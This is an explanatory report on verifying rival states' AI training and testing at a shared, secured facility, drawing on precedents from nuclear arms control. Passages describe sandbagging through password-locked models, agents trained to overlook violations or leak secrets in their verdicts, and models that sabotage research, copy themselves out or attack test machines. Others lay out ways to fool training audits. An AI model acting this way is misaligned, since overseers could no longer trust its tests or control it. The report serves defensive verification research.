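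A wait of 62 hours is tolerable after months of training. The computing needed to re-run the training is a bigger constraint on the facility's size. If the company trained its model on 100,000 chips for 90 days, re-running a tenth of that would take 10,000 similar chips another 90 days. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost $300 million, not including the building. A facility with 1,000 chips could re-run only 1% in the same time, and would have an 18% chance of catching at least one of the 20 altered segments. So a facility that audits only inference could be quite small, while one that re-runs large parts of the biggest training runs would itself be a major AI data centre.

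### When honest results don't match

An honest company's results may also fail to match exactly because computers round numbers. A chip that keeps only three digits would round 100 plus 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. But if it first added the two small numbers to get 0.8, and then added 100, it would round the answer to 101. AI chips add up very long lists of numbers, often in whatever order the parts are ready.

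In training, each small difference affects every later step. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that two runs of the same procedure on the same machines therefore produce different weights. A checker can't simply repeat the whole run and compare the two models' hashes, because the hashes won't match.

This problem is now largely solved for inference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a checker can reproduce answers exactly on Nvidia chips without slowing the original work. The operator has to record details such as the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions and how it divided the work between chips. It also has to record how many requests the chips processed together, unless it uses software whose results don't depend on this, as DeepSeek-V4 does. The main exception is software that lets several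 parts of a chip add to the same number in an unpredictable order.

The Verifier can then examine the rounding errors in the Prover's answers. Different chips and software produce different errors, so a Prover that lies about its equipment may give answers with the wrong pattern. This could expose a company that claimed to use all its chips for one model while running something else on some of them.

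Baker and colleagues describe other ways to make inference repeatable. If a model chooses some of its words at random, the Prover can save the seed, the number from which the random choices were generated. Some models contain many specialised parts and send each request to those that are suitable and available, so the checker may need to repeat all the requests that were processed together. Operators could also use whole numbers instead of decimals, because adding whole numbers doesn't require rounding.

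Training can also be repeated exactly. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on what it called fully deterministic infrastructure. But *OVIG* notes that the necessary changes can make training more expensive or alter the normal setup, which makes exact replay hard to deploy on highly optimised systems. Most proposals therefore allow a small error.

That tolerance leaves room for cheating. Suppose the checker accepts a relative error of 1%. In every segment, a company could shift the weights by just under 1% of the distance they would have moved in honest training. If it always shifted them in the same direction, the changes over 1,000 segments could add up to about ten segments' worth of movement without any segment failing the check. Baker and colleagues are somewhat reassured by experiments by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in which random hardware differences were small compared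 with the signs of cheating. But those experiments covered only some kinds of cheating, so the tolerance would have to be as small as possible without failing honest training.

### Records that reproduce perfectly but are false

A perfect match doesn't prove that the training happened as the company says. Baker and colleagues give the example of a company that hides a finished set of weights in what looks like training data and writes "training" code that only copies them into the model. Whenever the checker runs the code, it gets exactly the recorded result.

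The checker has to establish that the declared work produces the claimed result, and that nobody could feasibly have produced the record without doing the work. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud call these properties faithfulness and uniqueness. Re-execution tests faithfulness but not uniqueness.

One defence against the hidden weights is to require the code to have the normal structure of training. In training, the software calculates a gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust the weights to make fewer errors on the latest data. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring every step to take this form:

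new weights = old weights + *u*(*g*<sub>1</sub>, …, *g*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *g*<sub>1</sub> to *g*<sub>*i*</sub> are the gradients so far, and *u* is the rule that turns them into an adjustment. The rule would have to be short, perhaps under 10,000 characters of code, so that nobody could hide a model in it. The checker could also replace the company's gradient calculation with its own. This would make it much harder for the company to copy in finished weights, because any change would have to be computed from genuine gradients.

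A company might still design the data so that genuine gradients lead to the weights it wants. This usually depends on using a particular data order or specially chosen starting weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud therefore proposed making both verifiably random. The company would commit to its data before learning the random number that determines the order.

Shuffling the training data works poorly for reinforcement learning. The model often produces its own data during training, by attempting tasks and receiving scores, so the company can't shuffle that data in advance. This is a serious gap because developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the company didn't generate the data in a way that would help it cheat, but nobody has shown how to do this reliably.

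The company could also combine records of the first half of one run and the second half of another and present them as a single run. Every segment would be genuine except the one where the two halves meet, and a Verifier that re-ran 100 of the 1,000 segments would have only a 10% chance of choosing that one.

For this reason, the Verifier also needs tests that use little enough computing to run on every segment. It can look for a sudden jump in the weights, for instance. Models also tend to predict data unusually well just after training on it, so the Verifier can test whether a checkpoint does this for the documents it was supposedly just trained on. This test only requires running the model on some of the data, which takes far less computing than training it again.

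A company might exaggerate how much work it did. It could add useless calculations to its declared code, skip them when running the code, and use the freed chips for a secret project while still appearing to have accounted for all its computing. The checker could look for calculations that don't affect the result, but Baker and colleagues consider this kind of cheating one of the harder ones to detect.

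Together, these tests would make it difficult to fake a training run. But most rely on how training usually behaves, not on a mathematical guarantee, and researchers have tested them only in limited experiments. A zero-knowledge proof could provide a guarantee, but current versions need far too much computing for large training runs. Until that changes, the Verifier has to accept that the Prover may find an attack nobody has thought of.

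### Testing the finished model

Genuine records don't show whether a model is dangerous. Scher and Thiergart write that to find this out, the facility has to run effective tests on the correct model while protecting both sides' secrets.

Commitments and confidential computing help with the first two. The facility can hash the model it is testing to confirm that it is the one the company trained. When the company deploys the model, the same hash should appear in its data centres' records. Without this check, the company could submit a harmless model for testing and give its customers a different one.

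Effectiveness is harder. A tester can ask the model questions, examine what happens inside it, or fine-tune it to see whether extra training brings out a hidden ability. But users often keep discovering new abilities for months after a model's release. Harack and colleagues therefore regard test results as a lower limit on what a model can do. A model that fails to design a dangerous virus in the test may still be able to do it if asked in the right way.

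A company could also train its model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Harack and colleagues describe a model that shows a dangerous ability only after receiving a secret password. Fine-tuning might not reveal the ability, because it strengthens whatever traces of an ability are visible, and a well-locked model might not show any.

The records in a shared facility may give testers a better chance of detecting a hidden ability than the model alone would. The company had to teach the model the password somehow, so the training data or code might contain evidence of it. Harack and colleagues are unsure whether testers could find this evidence, particularly if the company disguised it in the data. They also suggest using the company's secret code to train a series of smaller models on data the testers know is clean. This would show how the models' abilities grow with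 size, and therefore how capable the full model should be. If the full model was much worse at biology than expected, even though its training data contained plenty of biology, the company would need to explain the difference.

Instead of relying on these tests, an agreement could ban models above a certain size, set slightly below the smallest model that anyone thinks could be dangerous. The facility would then only have to confirm each model's size. But this would also ban many harmless models, and the limit would have to fall as developers learned to make smaller models more capable.

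Even a reliable test of one model could miss a dangerous system, because several models might each pass and become dangerous when a company connects them. An AI agent that uses the internet can also exchange information with the outside, so a record of what happened inside the data centre may not fully explain what the agent did. Harack and colleagues write that their scheme alone cannot verify this kind of work. This is a significant limitation for any agreement on how states use AI, because agents now do much of their work with outside tools.

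### Who checks the tests?

The Verifier can cheat as well. Harack and colleagues imagine a test that secretly checks whether a military model can recognise a particular camouflage pattern. If it can't, the Verifier has learned how to hide from the Prover's weapons. Limiting results to a pass or fail is good protection against the theft of a 14-terabyte checkpoint, but it wouldn't prevent this leak, because the answer takes up only one bit.

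Both sides can deal with part of this problem by reading the code before it runs, including checking what happens when the program fails. If the Verifier could make the program crash whenever the model recognised the camouflage, the crash would reveal the answer even if the program produced no result. The two sides could agree on how many unexplained crashes they will tolerate.

Harack describes how the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the AI developer Anthropic demonstrated this kind of joint inspection. They showed how several organisations can inspect code together and then run it on private data from more than one of them, without revealing that data to each other. The design relies on hardware that can keep a computation secret, such as chips with confidential computing. Harack thinks AI companies and the bodies that oversee them could already use the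 approach at scale.

The demonstration is good evidence that the method is practical for organisations that want it to succeed. It is much weaker evidence that two rival governments could use it, because confidential computing might not withstand attacks by a great power. Joint inspection also shows only what a program does with the data it receives, so a shared facility would still need commitments and re-execution to check whether the data came from a real training run.

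The Prover can't check the Verifier's questions by reading the code, because the Verifier keeps them secret. The Prover could demand a program that checks the questions, but then the Verifier would want to know what that program checked for, and so on. Harack and colleagues call this the "Who watches the watchers?" problem and do not claim to have solved it.

Some partial solutions have been proposed. The Verifier could commit to its questions before finding out how the Prover will check them. The Prover might then use a program that looks for questions about camouflage, and the Verifier would have to either let it run or refuse a reasonable check in front of other countries. Each program would be useful only once, because afterwards the Verifier would know how to get around it. Alternatively, the facility could replace some of the secret questions with public ones on the same subject. If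 the test then behaved very differently, the Verifier had probably misdescribed it. Experts from neutral countries could also examine the secret questions.

### Deterrence, and cheating that looks like a fault

No combination of these checks will catch everything, but it may not need to. In 2007, the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell described what they called a covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but doesn't want anyone to find out. Such an adversary should hold back if:

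chance of discovery × cost of discovery > gain from cheating

Suppose a state would lose 20 times as much if caught altering one training segment as it could gain from the alteration. Even a 10% chance of being caught would then be enough to deter it, because its expected loss would be twice the gain. If it cheated every month at that risk, its chance of being caught within a year would be about 72%.

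A Verifier has an easier job than someone defending a computer network, because a state that wants to stay in an agreement has to avoid detection by every check, while an open attacker can keep trying until something works. This doesn't hold if the state doesn't mind being discovered. A government that expected a secret project to give it a decisive military advantage within months might accept almost any risk.

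Checking records by re-running computations assumes that the Verifier can tell cheating from accidental errors. A re-run that gives the wrong answer could be evidence of a breach, but it could also result from a software bug, a damaged file or a cosmic ray that changed a number in a chip's memory. If the Verifier has an 88% chance of finding a false segment, but the Prover has a 90% chance of passing it off as a fault, the chance that the Prover will face any consequences falls to about 9%. If the Verifier instead treats every error as a breach, it will soon accuse an honest state, and the agreement may collapse.

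Genuine faults can cause mismatches. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found about one to thirty memory errors per billion hours of device operation. At the higher rate, a data centre with 100,000 devices would have about two a month. Software bugs are probably a more common cause, and harder to predict.

The two sides could test the system together before the agreement takes effect to learn what normal faults look like. They could also repeat a failed check, because an error caused by a cosmic ray should not recur. Several failures would be stronger evidence of cheating than one. If honest faults affected one segment in 10,000 and occurred independently, the chance of finding two or more in a sample of 100 would be about 1 in 20,000. But a single bug could affect many segments, so the Verifier would have to rule that out before making an accusation.

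If the cause were still unclear, the two sides would need an agreed way to investigate further. They might first repeat the audit at another shared facility. After that, somebody may have to look at the secret records.

#### Human assessors who can send one bit

Harack and colleagues suggest bringing in human assessors for such cases. People can notice and follow up on things that a test's designers didn't expect. An expert could read a short plan describing how a company intends to use its model, but nobody can read petabytes of training data or make sense of a trillion weights by looking at them.

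The assessors would work inside the shared facility and could see only what the Prover had agreed to show them. At the end, they would send both governments one bit for each judgement, indicating whether the records comply. They could do this simply by raising a flag visible from far outside the building.

Microsoft and Huawei have both let governments examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms, so there is some precedent for showing commercial secrets to outsiders. But an assessor in a shared facility might see information that would be extremely valuable to a rival state, and could not be made to forget it.

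Harack and colleagues therefore consider restricting what assessors can do after they finish. A moderate version would ban them from working for any government or major AI company for several years. In the most extreme version, they would live and work for years in a place with no connection to the outside world, where the Prover could check that they weren't passing anything on. They could check the most sensitive records first, then use their remaining time in isolation to check less sensitive ones. Harack and colleagues think the extreme version would be unworkable in most situations, but that a few people and their governments might accept it if the alternative were the collapse of an important agreement.

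AI agents could take over some of this work. Baker and colleagues point out that an agent can design new tests in response to what it finds, as a human would, and that the facility can erase its memory afterwards. When they wrote in 2025, they were unsure when agents would be capable and reliable enough. Agents have since become much better at long technical tasks, so trust may now be the greater obstacle. Each government would have to be confident that the other had not trained the agent to overlook certain violations or to leak secrets through the wording of its verdict. A one-bit verdict would prevent such leaks, but to rule out training to overlook violations, the two sides would have to audit the agent with the same imperfect tests for hidden behaviour that they use on each other's models.

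## Securing the building and controlling what leaves it

The checks in the previous section work only if both sides can trust the building. American engineers could hide a transmitter in a wall and leak China's secrets, however carefully both governments had read the software. Chinese engineers could swap one of the machines for a lookalike that always reports a pass. Each government has to rule out such tricks before it sends anything to the site, and keep doing so while the site is open.

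### Building and maintaining the site

Both sides can most easily trust a building if they design it together and watch it being built. The United States learned this when it let Soviet contractors cast concrete sections for its new Moscow embassy off-site in the early 1980s. Inspectors later found listening devices inside the sections. The United States stopped work in 1985 and eventually replaced the top floors using its own workers and materials.

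Converting an existing data centre would be faster, but at least one side would not have seen what went into the walls. That side's inspectors could strip the rooms back to the bare structure, or the two sides could build a new sealed room inside the old building and treat everything outside it as hostile.

Ordinary parts such as cameras and locks need checking too. Suppose China supplies 20 identical cameras, and the Americans choose ten at random to take apart. If China had tampered with five, the Americans would have a 98% chance of finding at least one. If it had tampered with only one, the chance would be 50%, so the most important spots would need cameras from both sides. AI chips are harder to check because nobody knows how to search an advanced chip for hidden flaws without destroying it.

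If the two sides test a machine separately, the side that tests it last could tamper with it. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest that engineers from both sides examine each item together at a joint testing site.

Once the machines are in place, the two sides would list each one with its position and connections, and remove anything not on the list. Nuclear inspectors have done similar work for decades, and Harack and colleagues think the method would carry over well to data centres. The main difficulty is that electronics keep shrinking. A transmitter can be tiny, and someone might fly one in on a small drone.

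After the first thorough inspection, inspectors would return at random, whenever one side demanded a visit, and whenever anyone wanted to change the equipment. Between visits, seals would show whether somebody had opened a cabinet, while cameras, radar and vibration sensors could detect people moving around. The machines could also respond to coded challenges every few seconds, leaving little time to alter one unnoticed. But AI chips often fail, so a machine that stops responding might be broken rather than tampered with.

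*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes linking these pieces so that outsiders could check the machines' attestations alongside tamper-evident cameras and records of who had entered. Much of the technology exists, but there are no standards that an agreement could refer to. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers still need to develop. A state could also buy the same seals and sensors and practise defeating them for years before trying it at the real site.

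So the site also needs guards. The simplest rule is that nobody is ever alone with the machines, and that every pair of guards or technicians includes one person from each side.

Frequent repairs would make this rule harder to follow. In 2024, Meta reported that faulty chips or chip memory had interrupted the training of Llama 3 roughly 200 times in 54 days, on a cluster of 16,384 chips. At that rate, a shared facility with 1,000 chips would have a fault every four or five days. Each repair means opening a cabinet and bringing in a new part, and Harack and colleagues would want an inspector present. It may be better to install 100 spare chips, for about $3 million, and leave failed chips in place until an annual repair visit. A failed chip can make others in the same server unusable, though, so the facility might need more than 100 spares. Broken parts that could still hold data should never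 leave the building, and the two sides could destroy them together on site.

### Thirteen years at a factory gate

The closest precedent for this kind of monitoring is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of ground-launched missiles. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, had assembled the banned SS-20 and would continue to assemble the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages differed in length by 20 centimetres.

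The treaty let up to 30 American inspectors watch the factory around the clock for up to 13 years, starting in July 1988. They patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter and checked every vehicle that came out, but they could not go inside the factory. If a vehicle was big and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, they could measure its cargo and scan it with X-rays. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened and look inside. The treaty's inspection protocol, published by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed the factory one main gate and no more than two other exits, which had to have sensors.

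Soviet inspectors had matching rights at a rocket motor factory in Magna, Utah. The Federation of American Scientists reports that 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left the plant each week. The inspectors could ignore most of them, because they were interested only in cargo above an agreed size.

This was a serious intrusion for both countries. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, the American compound was 50 yards from the main exit of a plant that made some of the Soviet Union's most modern missiles. The inspectors lived on about 2.5 acres, had to ask a day in advance to leave, and went out only with an escort. Each side could reject inspectors proposed by the other. The host examined the inspectors' equipment on arrival and stored it in a secure place that neither side could open alone.

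The X-ray scanner caused the worst dispute, which the Federation of American Scientists describes in detail. In early 1990, Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures and the way it stored data on magnetic tape. On 1 March, the inspectors asked to scan a railcar, and the Soviets refused. The railcar sat for eight days under constant watch in a building at the American compound. The Soviets then took it out and sent two more missiles through the gate without scans. The US Secretary of State, James Baker, protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries spent five days at the factory working out new procedures. The scanner was in use by the end of March, almost 21 months after the inspectors had arrived.

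The two governments settled this dispute partly because the treaty had set up a joint commission where they could raise it. The commission met 26 times in 13 years and agreed 16 amendments to the inspection arrangements, according to a US government fact sheet from International Information Programs. The Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed* reports that the monitoring ended on schedule at midnight on 31 May 2001. A shared facility would need a similar body, and the two sides should expect to argue about details such as how long to keep camera footage.

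Votkinsk is good evidence that rivals can tolerate years of monitoring at a very sensitive site, but weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch stolen data. The inspectors at Magna were looking for objects over 3.68 metres long, whereas a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fits on a 2-terabyte memory card smaller than a postage stamp. Guards at a shared facility would have to search every person as well as every vehicle, and check what goes in as well as what comes out. Letting very few people in would help.

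### Four digital perimeters

Harack and colleagues propose a digital perimeter to control data that leaves over a cable, since physical searches don't. They describe four ways to make one, all of which assume that inspectors have already checked the machines inside and that guards control who enters.

The strictest option is an air gap, meaning no cable or radio link connects the site to the outside world. Couriers bring encrypted files on drives, and the keys travel separately. This stops anyone from attacking the site over a network or sending data out that way. It doesn't stop a person from carrying data out, and it is hard to ensure that no radio signal or sound from inside carries information.

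An air gap need not slow down the largest deliveries. The training records that took 62 hours to send in the earlier example would fit on 28 drives of 100 terabytes each, which one courier could carry in a suitcase. Small deliveries would be delayed more. If a test program had a bug, sending the corrected version would take seconds over a cable but perhaps a day by courier.

A monitored network keeps the cables and records everything that crosses them, using the kind of tap described earlier. Monitors can also sit at the entrance to each pod, so a secret transfer would have to get past at least two of them. The method can still miss data hidden inside permitted traffic, and it offers much less protection if an attacker can reach the equipment. Data could travel at close to the full speed of the link if the monitors keep up. Harack and colleagues leave open whether engineers can build monitors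 this fast that both sides can trust.

Double encryption applies the two-key lock described earlier for finished models to everything that leaves the site, so it matters much less if somebody copies the data. Harack and colleagues call this a cryptographic boundary. But it doesn't protect data that leaves by another route, and it makes the keys very valuable. A model may take up 2 terabytes, while a key is often only 256 bits long. If the Verifier had a locked copy of the model, it would need to steal only the Prover's key. Encryption takes some computing time, but the longest delays would probably come from one side withholding its key.

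The fourth option combines double encryption with a monitored network. A thief would have to copy the data without leaving a record and get the other side's key. This gives the strongest protection of any site with a network connection, but it has the delays of both methods, and Harack and colleagues warn that complicated combinations of cryptographic systems can fail in new ways. Like the other three, it can't show what the machines inside are doing.

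An air gap seems best for a facility that only audits, because such a facility receives a few large deliveries and sends out very short results. A facility that served users all day would need a connection, so it would have to rely on one of the other methods.

### Watching a building that sends nothing out

Air gaps make it hard to monitor a site remotely. The Chinese government would want to watch the site from Beijing so that it knew immediately if someone opened a cabinet. But a live camera feed is an outgoing data link, and somebody could hide secrets in it. If the cameras send nothing out, the government has to rely on recordings and guards at the site, and the other side may have tampered with the recordings or bribed the guards. Harack and colleagues raise this problem without solving it, but they point out that it is easier to handle at a site with cables, because the two sides can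 agree exactly which signals may leave.

One partial solution would be to copy the layout at Votkinsk, where the inspectors had telephone lines to their embassy but the factory stayed closed to them. The machines would be in an inner room that sends nothing out. Guards and cameras would watch its walls and door from outside, and only they could communicate with the two capitals. The cameras couldn't leak what happens inside the room because they couldn't see it, but they would also miss any tampering with the machines, so the room would have to stay locked and unoccupied except during joint visits.

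The two sides could also allow one very slow signal out of the inner room. At one bit a second, leaking a 2-terabyte model would take about 500,000 years, but leaking a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes, so a speed limit would protect the models but not the keys. It would be safer to send the same signal at the same times every day, so that it could convey only that it had stopped. If it did stop, the two sides would go in together to find out why. To prevent anyone from sending commands back along the line, they could use an optical link with only a light source at the inner end and only a detector at the outer end.

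Computers also leak information unintentionally through heat, noise and radio emissions, as well as power use. Shielded walls and filtered power supplies help, but a sensor that the Verifier installs to detect tampering may pick up some of the same information. Its readings would need the same protection as the power recordings discussed earlier. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, lists protecting AI chips against such leaks among important research areas that lack funding.

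### How strong the defences need to be

The usual scale for AI security has five levels and comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report. A company at Security Level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A shared facility would need Level 5, at which it could plausibly stop the most important operations of the world's most capable spy agencies. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), no company met even Level 3 in July 2025.

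A nonprofit task force has since begun to work out what Level 5 requires. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft would keep the network air-gapped from the outside world and put the models in separate enclaves, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Larger transfers would travel on encrypted drives. Shielding would block radio emissions, and two people would have to approve critical operations.

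The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and warns that they can't add some of the protections at short notice. It is also unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a major state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic. It sets out a design for a Level 5 site for running AI models, which it says engineers could build today with proven technology. The drawbacks are limited connections, fixed software and restricted access. A shared facility could accept most of these because it doesn't serve the public, but the fixed software would be a problem because the Verifier will want to run new tests.

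Both designs are for organisations that want to keep outsiders out. In a shared facility, each owner also has to guard against the other, whose staff are allowed inside. The task force doubts whether companies can vet their own employees well enough for Level 5 without government help. Neither government could properly vet the other's employees, so a shared facility would depend even more on people watching each other.

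The facility would also be an unusually attractive target. A spy who broke in might get models from both countries, rather than just one company's, along with the secret tests that each country uses to judge the other. Other states would want this material too. Training methods would be particularly hard to contain because, unlike a huge file of weights, they can fit in someone's head, as RAND points out in a later report. The facility could limit the damage from a break-in by handling one audit at a time and deleting the records before the next delivery arrives.

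### Encrypted deliveries after December 2026

Every delivery to the facility relies on encryption, and some encryption has turned out to be weaker than people thought. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies named no algorithms, and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* reports that they will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026).

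The companies say that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. That is less reassuring for a shared facility, which has to keep secrets for years from governments that will try hard to read them. A spy could copy an encrypted delivery today and keep it until somebody finds a way to break the encryption. The Prover could not protect that copy by switching to a better method later.

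Encrypting the data twice, even with devices from two suppliers, would protect against a mathematical flaw in the encryption only if the two layers relied on different mathematics. If both used the same method, one flaw could break both layers.

At least one of them should follow the post-quantum standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which are designed to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say that these standards rest on different mathematical principles and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster transition in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*.

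A new facility could use the newer standards from the start, but older equipment might cause trouble. If a chip's method of signing attestations proved unsafe, the facility might have to replace the chip.

The announcement also creates a political problem. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, so American officials may know how to exploit flaws that Chinese officials have only read about. China might also be reluctant to rely on standards from NIST, an American agency. Using two locks could help, with one following the NIST standards and the other using a method that China trusts. But the newer methods have been tested for less time, so the two sides should make sure they can replace either lock without rebuilding the site.

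### Models that could attack the facility

The models under test are also a security risk. Unreleased models helped to find these cryptographic weaknesses, and companies would bring similar models to a shared facility. A model that can find flaws in widely used cryptography might also find flaws in the facility's own defences. Thiergart and colleagues describe a kind of insider threat in which a model might sabotage research or copy itself out, but their first draft has no measures designed specifically for it. A state might also train a model to attack the testing machines, then claim the attack was an accident.

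Testers have to let a model try to break into computers to find out whether it can, so the facility can't avoid this risk by keeping the model idle. They could run the test on machines that hold nobody else's secrets and have no connection to the rest of the site, then erase the machines. The program that marks the model's answers still has to read them, so it should accept only short answers in a fixed format, which would give the model fewer ways to attack the program.

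## Whether rivals can trust the same chips

The strongest technical objection to a shared facility is that guards and sealed rooms can't reveal a flaw that was in a chip when it left the factory, though they can stop people from altering the chip once it is in the building. Both governments have to trust the facility's results, but American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design most of the chips that are fast enough for the work.

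If the facility uses Nvidia chips, Chinese officials might worry that the US government had pressed Nvidia to add a backdoor, a hidden function that somebody can trigger later. The chip would work normally until an American company's training records contained a certain sequence of numbers, and then it would report a pass whatever the records showed. If the facility used Huawei chips instead, American officials would have the same worry about the Chinese government.

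### Why inspecting the chip doesn't settle it

An advanced chip contains tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do its calculations, in dozens of layers. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image all the transistors without destroying the chip, and no way to prove that two chips are identical. If a state takes one chip apart and finds nothing wrong, it can't use that chip afterwards or be sure that other chips are the same.

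Some backdoors would be hard to find even then. Cankaya cites researchers who made one by changing only the dopants, the impurities that manufacturers add to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. They added no circuits and left the layout alone, so the change was almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues point to other work suggesting that a close scan might reveal such changes, but inspectors would need to know which part of the chip to scan.

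There are also many opportunities to tamper with a chip. One company usually designs it, another manufactures it, and others may package it, test it and build it into a server. The designer normally signs updates to the chip's basic software too. Someone with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would usually know about a change to an existing design, because it needs several layers of approval. That makes a late change risky, but the approval process offers less protection if the designer included a backdoor from the start, or if the flaw is an honest mistake that only one government has found.

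Attestation doesn't solve the problem, because the chip under suspicion produces the signed statement. A chip with a backdoor could correctly identify its software and still run it wrongly. Attestation is also vulnerable to people with physical access to the server. In 2025, academic researchers showed that such access and fairly cheap equipment were enough to defeat it on recent processors from leading manufacturers. Guards at a shared facility would make this much harder, but someone might have extracted a chip's signing key before the chip arrived.

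Chip security can improve. Baker and colleagues note that people often broke the secure boot on iPhones in the early to mid-2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones whose software is several years out of date. However, Apple wanted to fix its vulnerabilities, while rival governments have to worry that a chip's designer left some in on purpose.

### Thirty years of nuclear measuring devices

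Arms control researchers have been working on a similar problem for more than three decades. If a country agrees to dismantle a nuclear warhead, foreign inspectors will want to know that the object in the container isn't a dummy. A radiation detector could help, but its full readings would reveal secrets about the warhead's design. Researchers developed information barriers, which process the readings inside a closed device and show only a pass or fail result.

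The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing else, and the inspectors must be sure that the result comes from a real measurement. A host that owns the weapon, builds the device and controls the room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light", Alexander Glaser says in Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019). The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* therefore calls for equipment that both sides have approved, can't acquire sensitive information, and can do only the agreed tasks.

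*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviews several laboratories' attempts to build such a device. Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States began work on a system called CIVET in the late 1980s. For a later project with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, American researchers built a system that checked six properties of an object and needed five computers. Its successor ran partly on Windows XP. Sandia National Laboratories tried comparing each object's radiation with a reading from a known warhead. This took minutes instead of hours, but it required storing the reference reading, which was itself secret.

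Kütt and Glaser conclude that no inspection system had met both sides' needs. The host would have to allow it near a real weapon, and the inspectors would have to trust its result, perhaps after examining the system once it had been near the weapon. They blame a lack of trust in the electronics, which had become too complex for anyone to show that they contained no hidden switches.

The United Kingdom and Norway began a joint attempt in 2007, the first by a state with nuclear weapons and one without. Their 2015 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, describes a portable, battery-powered device made from ordinary commercial parts. It checked whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium was above an agreed threshold, without showing the ratio. In autumn 2012, the team tested it on samples of a few hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland, then modified it to improve its accuracy. By 2015,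 it could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the two countries were still working out how to interpret a result from an unknown object at a real weapons site.

An exercise at a British weapons establishment in 2010 showed why this was difficult. Norwegian inspectors played the fictional state of Luvania, and the British played its nuclear-armed treaty partner, Torland. For security reasons, the hosts withheld the building plans and wouldn't explain how the warhead containers were made. The inspectors couldn't tell whether someone could remove material by another route, whether their seals would work, or whether the hosts could fake the measurement, and they left without a suitable inspection plan.

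The United Kingdom and Norway are allies, so the United States and China would probably find this harder. A shared facility would avoid some difficulties, because both sides would know the building and could check digital records exactly against their hashes. But the computing would be much more demanding, because the facility has to run large AI models, while a nuclear verification device only has to count and compare radiation readings.

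### Reading a distrusted supplier's code

Britain has also reviewed software from a supplier it didn't trust. In 2010, Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, England, where security-cleared staff examined the company's equipment and source code for British telecoms networks. From 2014, a board chaired by a senior British cybersecurity official oversaw the work.

The board's 2019 report offered only limited assurance that the country could manage the risks in the long term. The staff could read the source code, but couldn't reliably confirm that the software in the networks came from that code. They also found poor engineering, including one product that contained 70 full copies of four versions of the same encryption library. British officials did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects. In 2020, after American sanctions restricted Huawei's access to chips, the British government banned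 purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment and ordered operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

The centre is good evidence that outsiders can review a company's secret code for years and find real flaws. Its experience also suggests that they may never become confident enough to rely on the code. A shared facility could avoid the worst of this problem by compiling its own software from code that both sides had read, and by using much less code. Baker and colleagues point out that the Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, while some programs for isolating different jobs on a computer have only tens of thousands. Engineers might be able to prove mathematically that such a small program does what its designers intended. These measures would not protect against a backdoor in the chip that runs the software.

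### Four ways to make a shared chip more trustworthy

#### Destroying a random sample

The two sides could buy more chips than they need, pick some at random after delivery, and take them apart. Laboratories already do this to investigate faulty chips, stripping away one layer at a time and scanning each with an electron microscope. Some chips have up to 100 layers, so this could be slow, but Baker and colleagues suggest stripping many copies to different depths and scanning them all at once. Inspectors could also scan only the parts that matter most for security.

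Suppose the facility needs 1,000 chips, and the two sides buy 1,100 and destroy 100 to inspect them, at a cost of about $3 million. The inspectors would have a better than 99% chance of picking at least one altered chip if the supplier had tampered with 5% of them, but only a 9% chance if it had tampered with a single chip. Tampering with many chips would therefore be very risky. But Harack and colleagues warn that even one altered chip inside a pod might give an attacker large amounts of secret data.

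Picking an altered chip helps only if the inspectors recognise the alteration. They would need to compare the chip with the designer's plans, and if the plans already contained a backdoor, every chip would match them. So the inspectors would also have to understand the plans, which are among a chip company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that disclosure might improve customers' confidence, and note reports that thieves have already taken much of this information, though the second argument seems unlikely to persuade Nvidia.

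#### Using very simple chips

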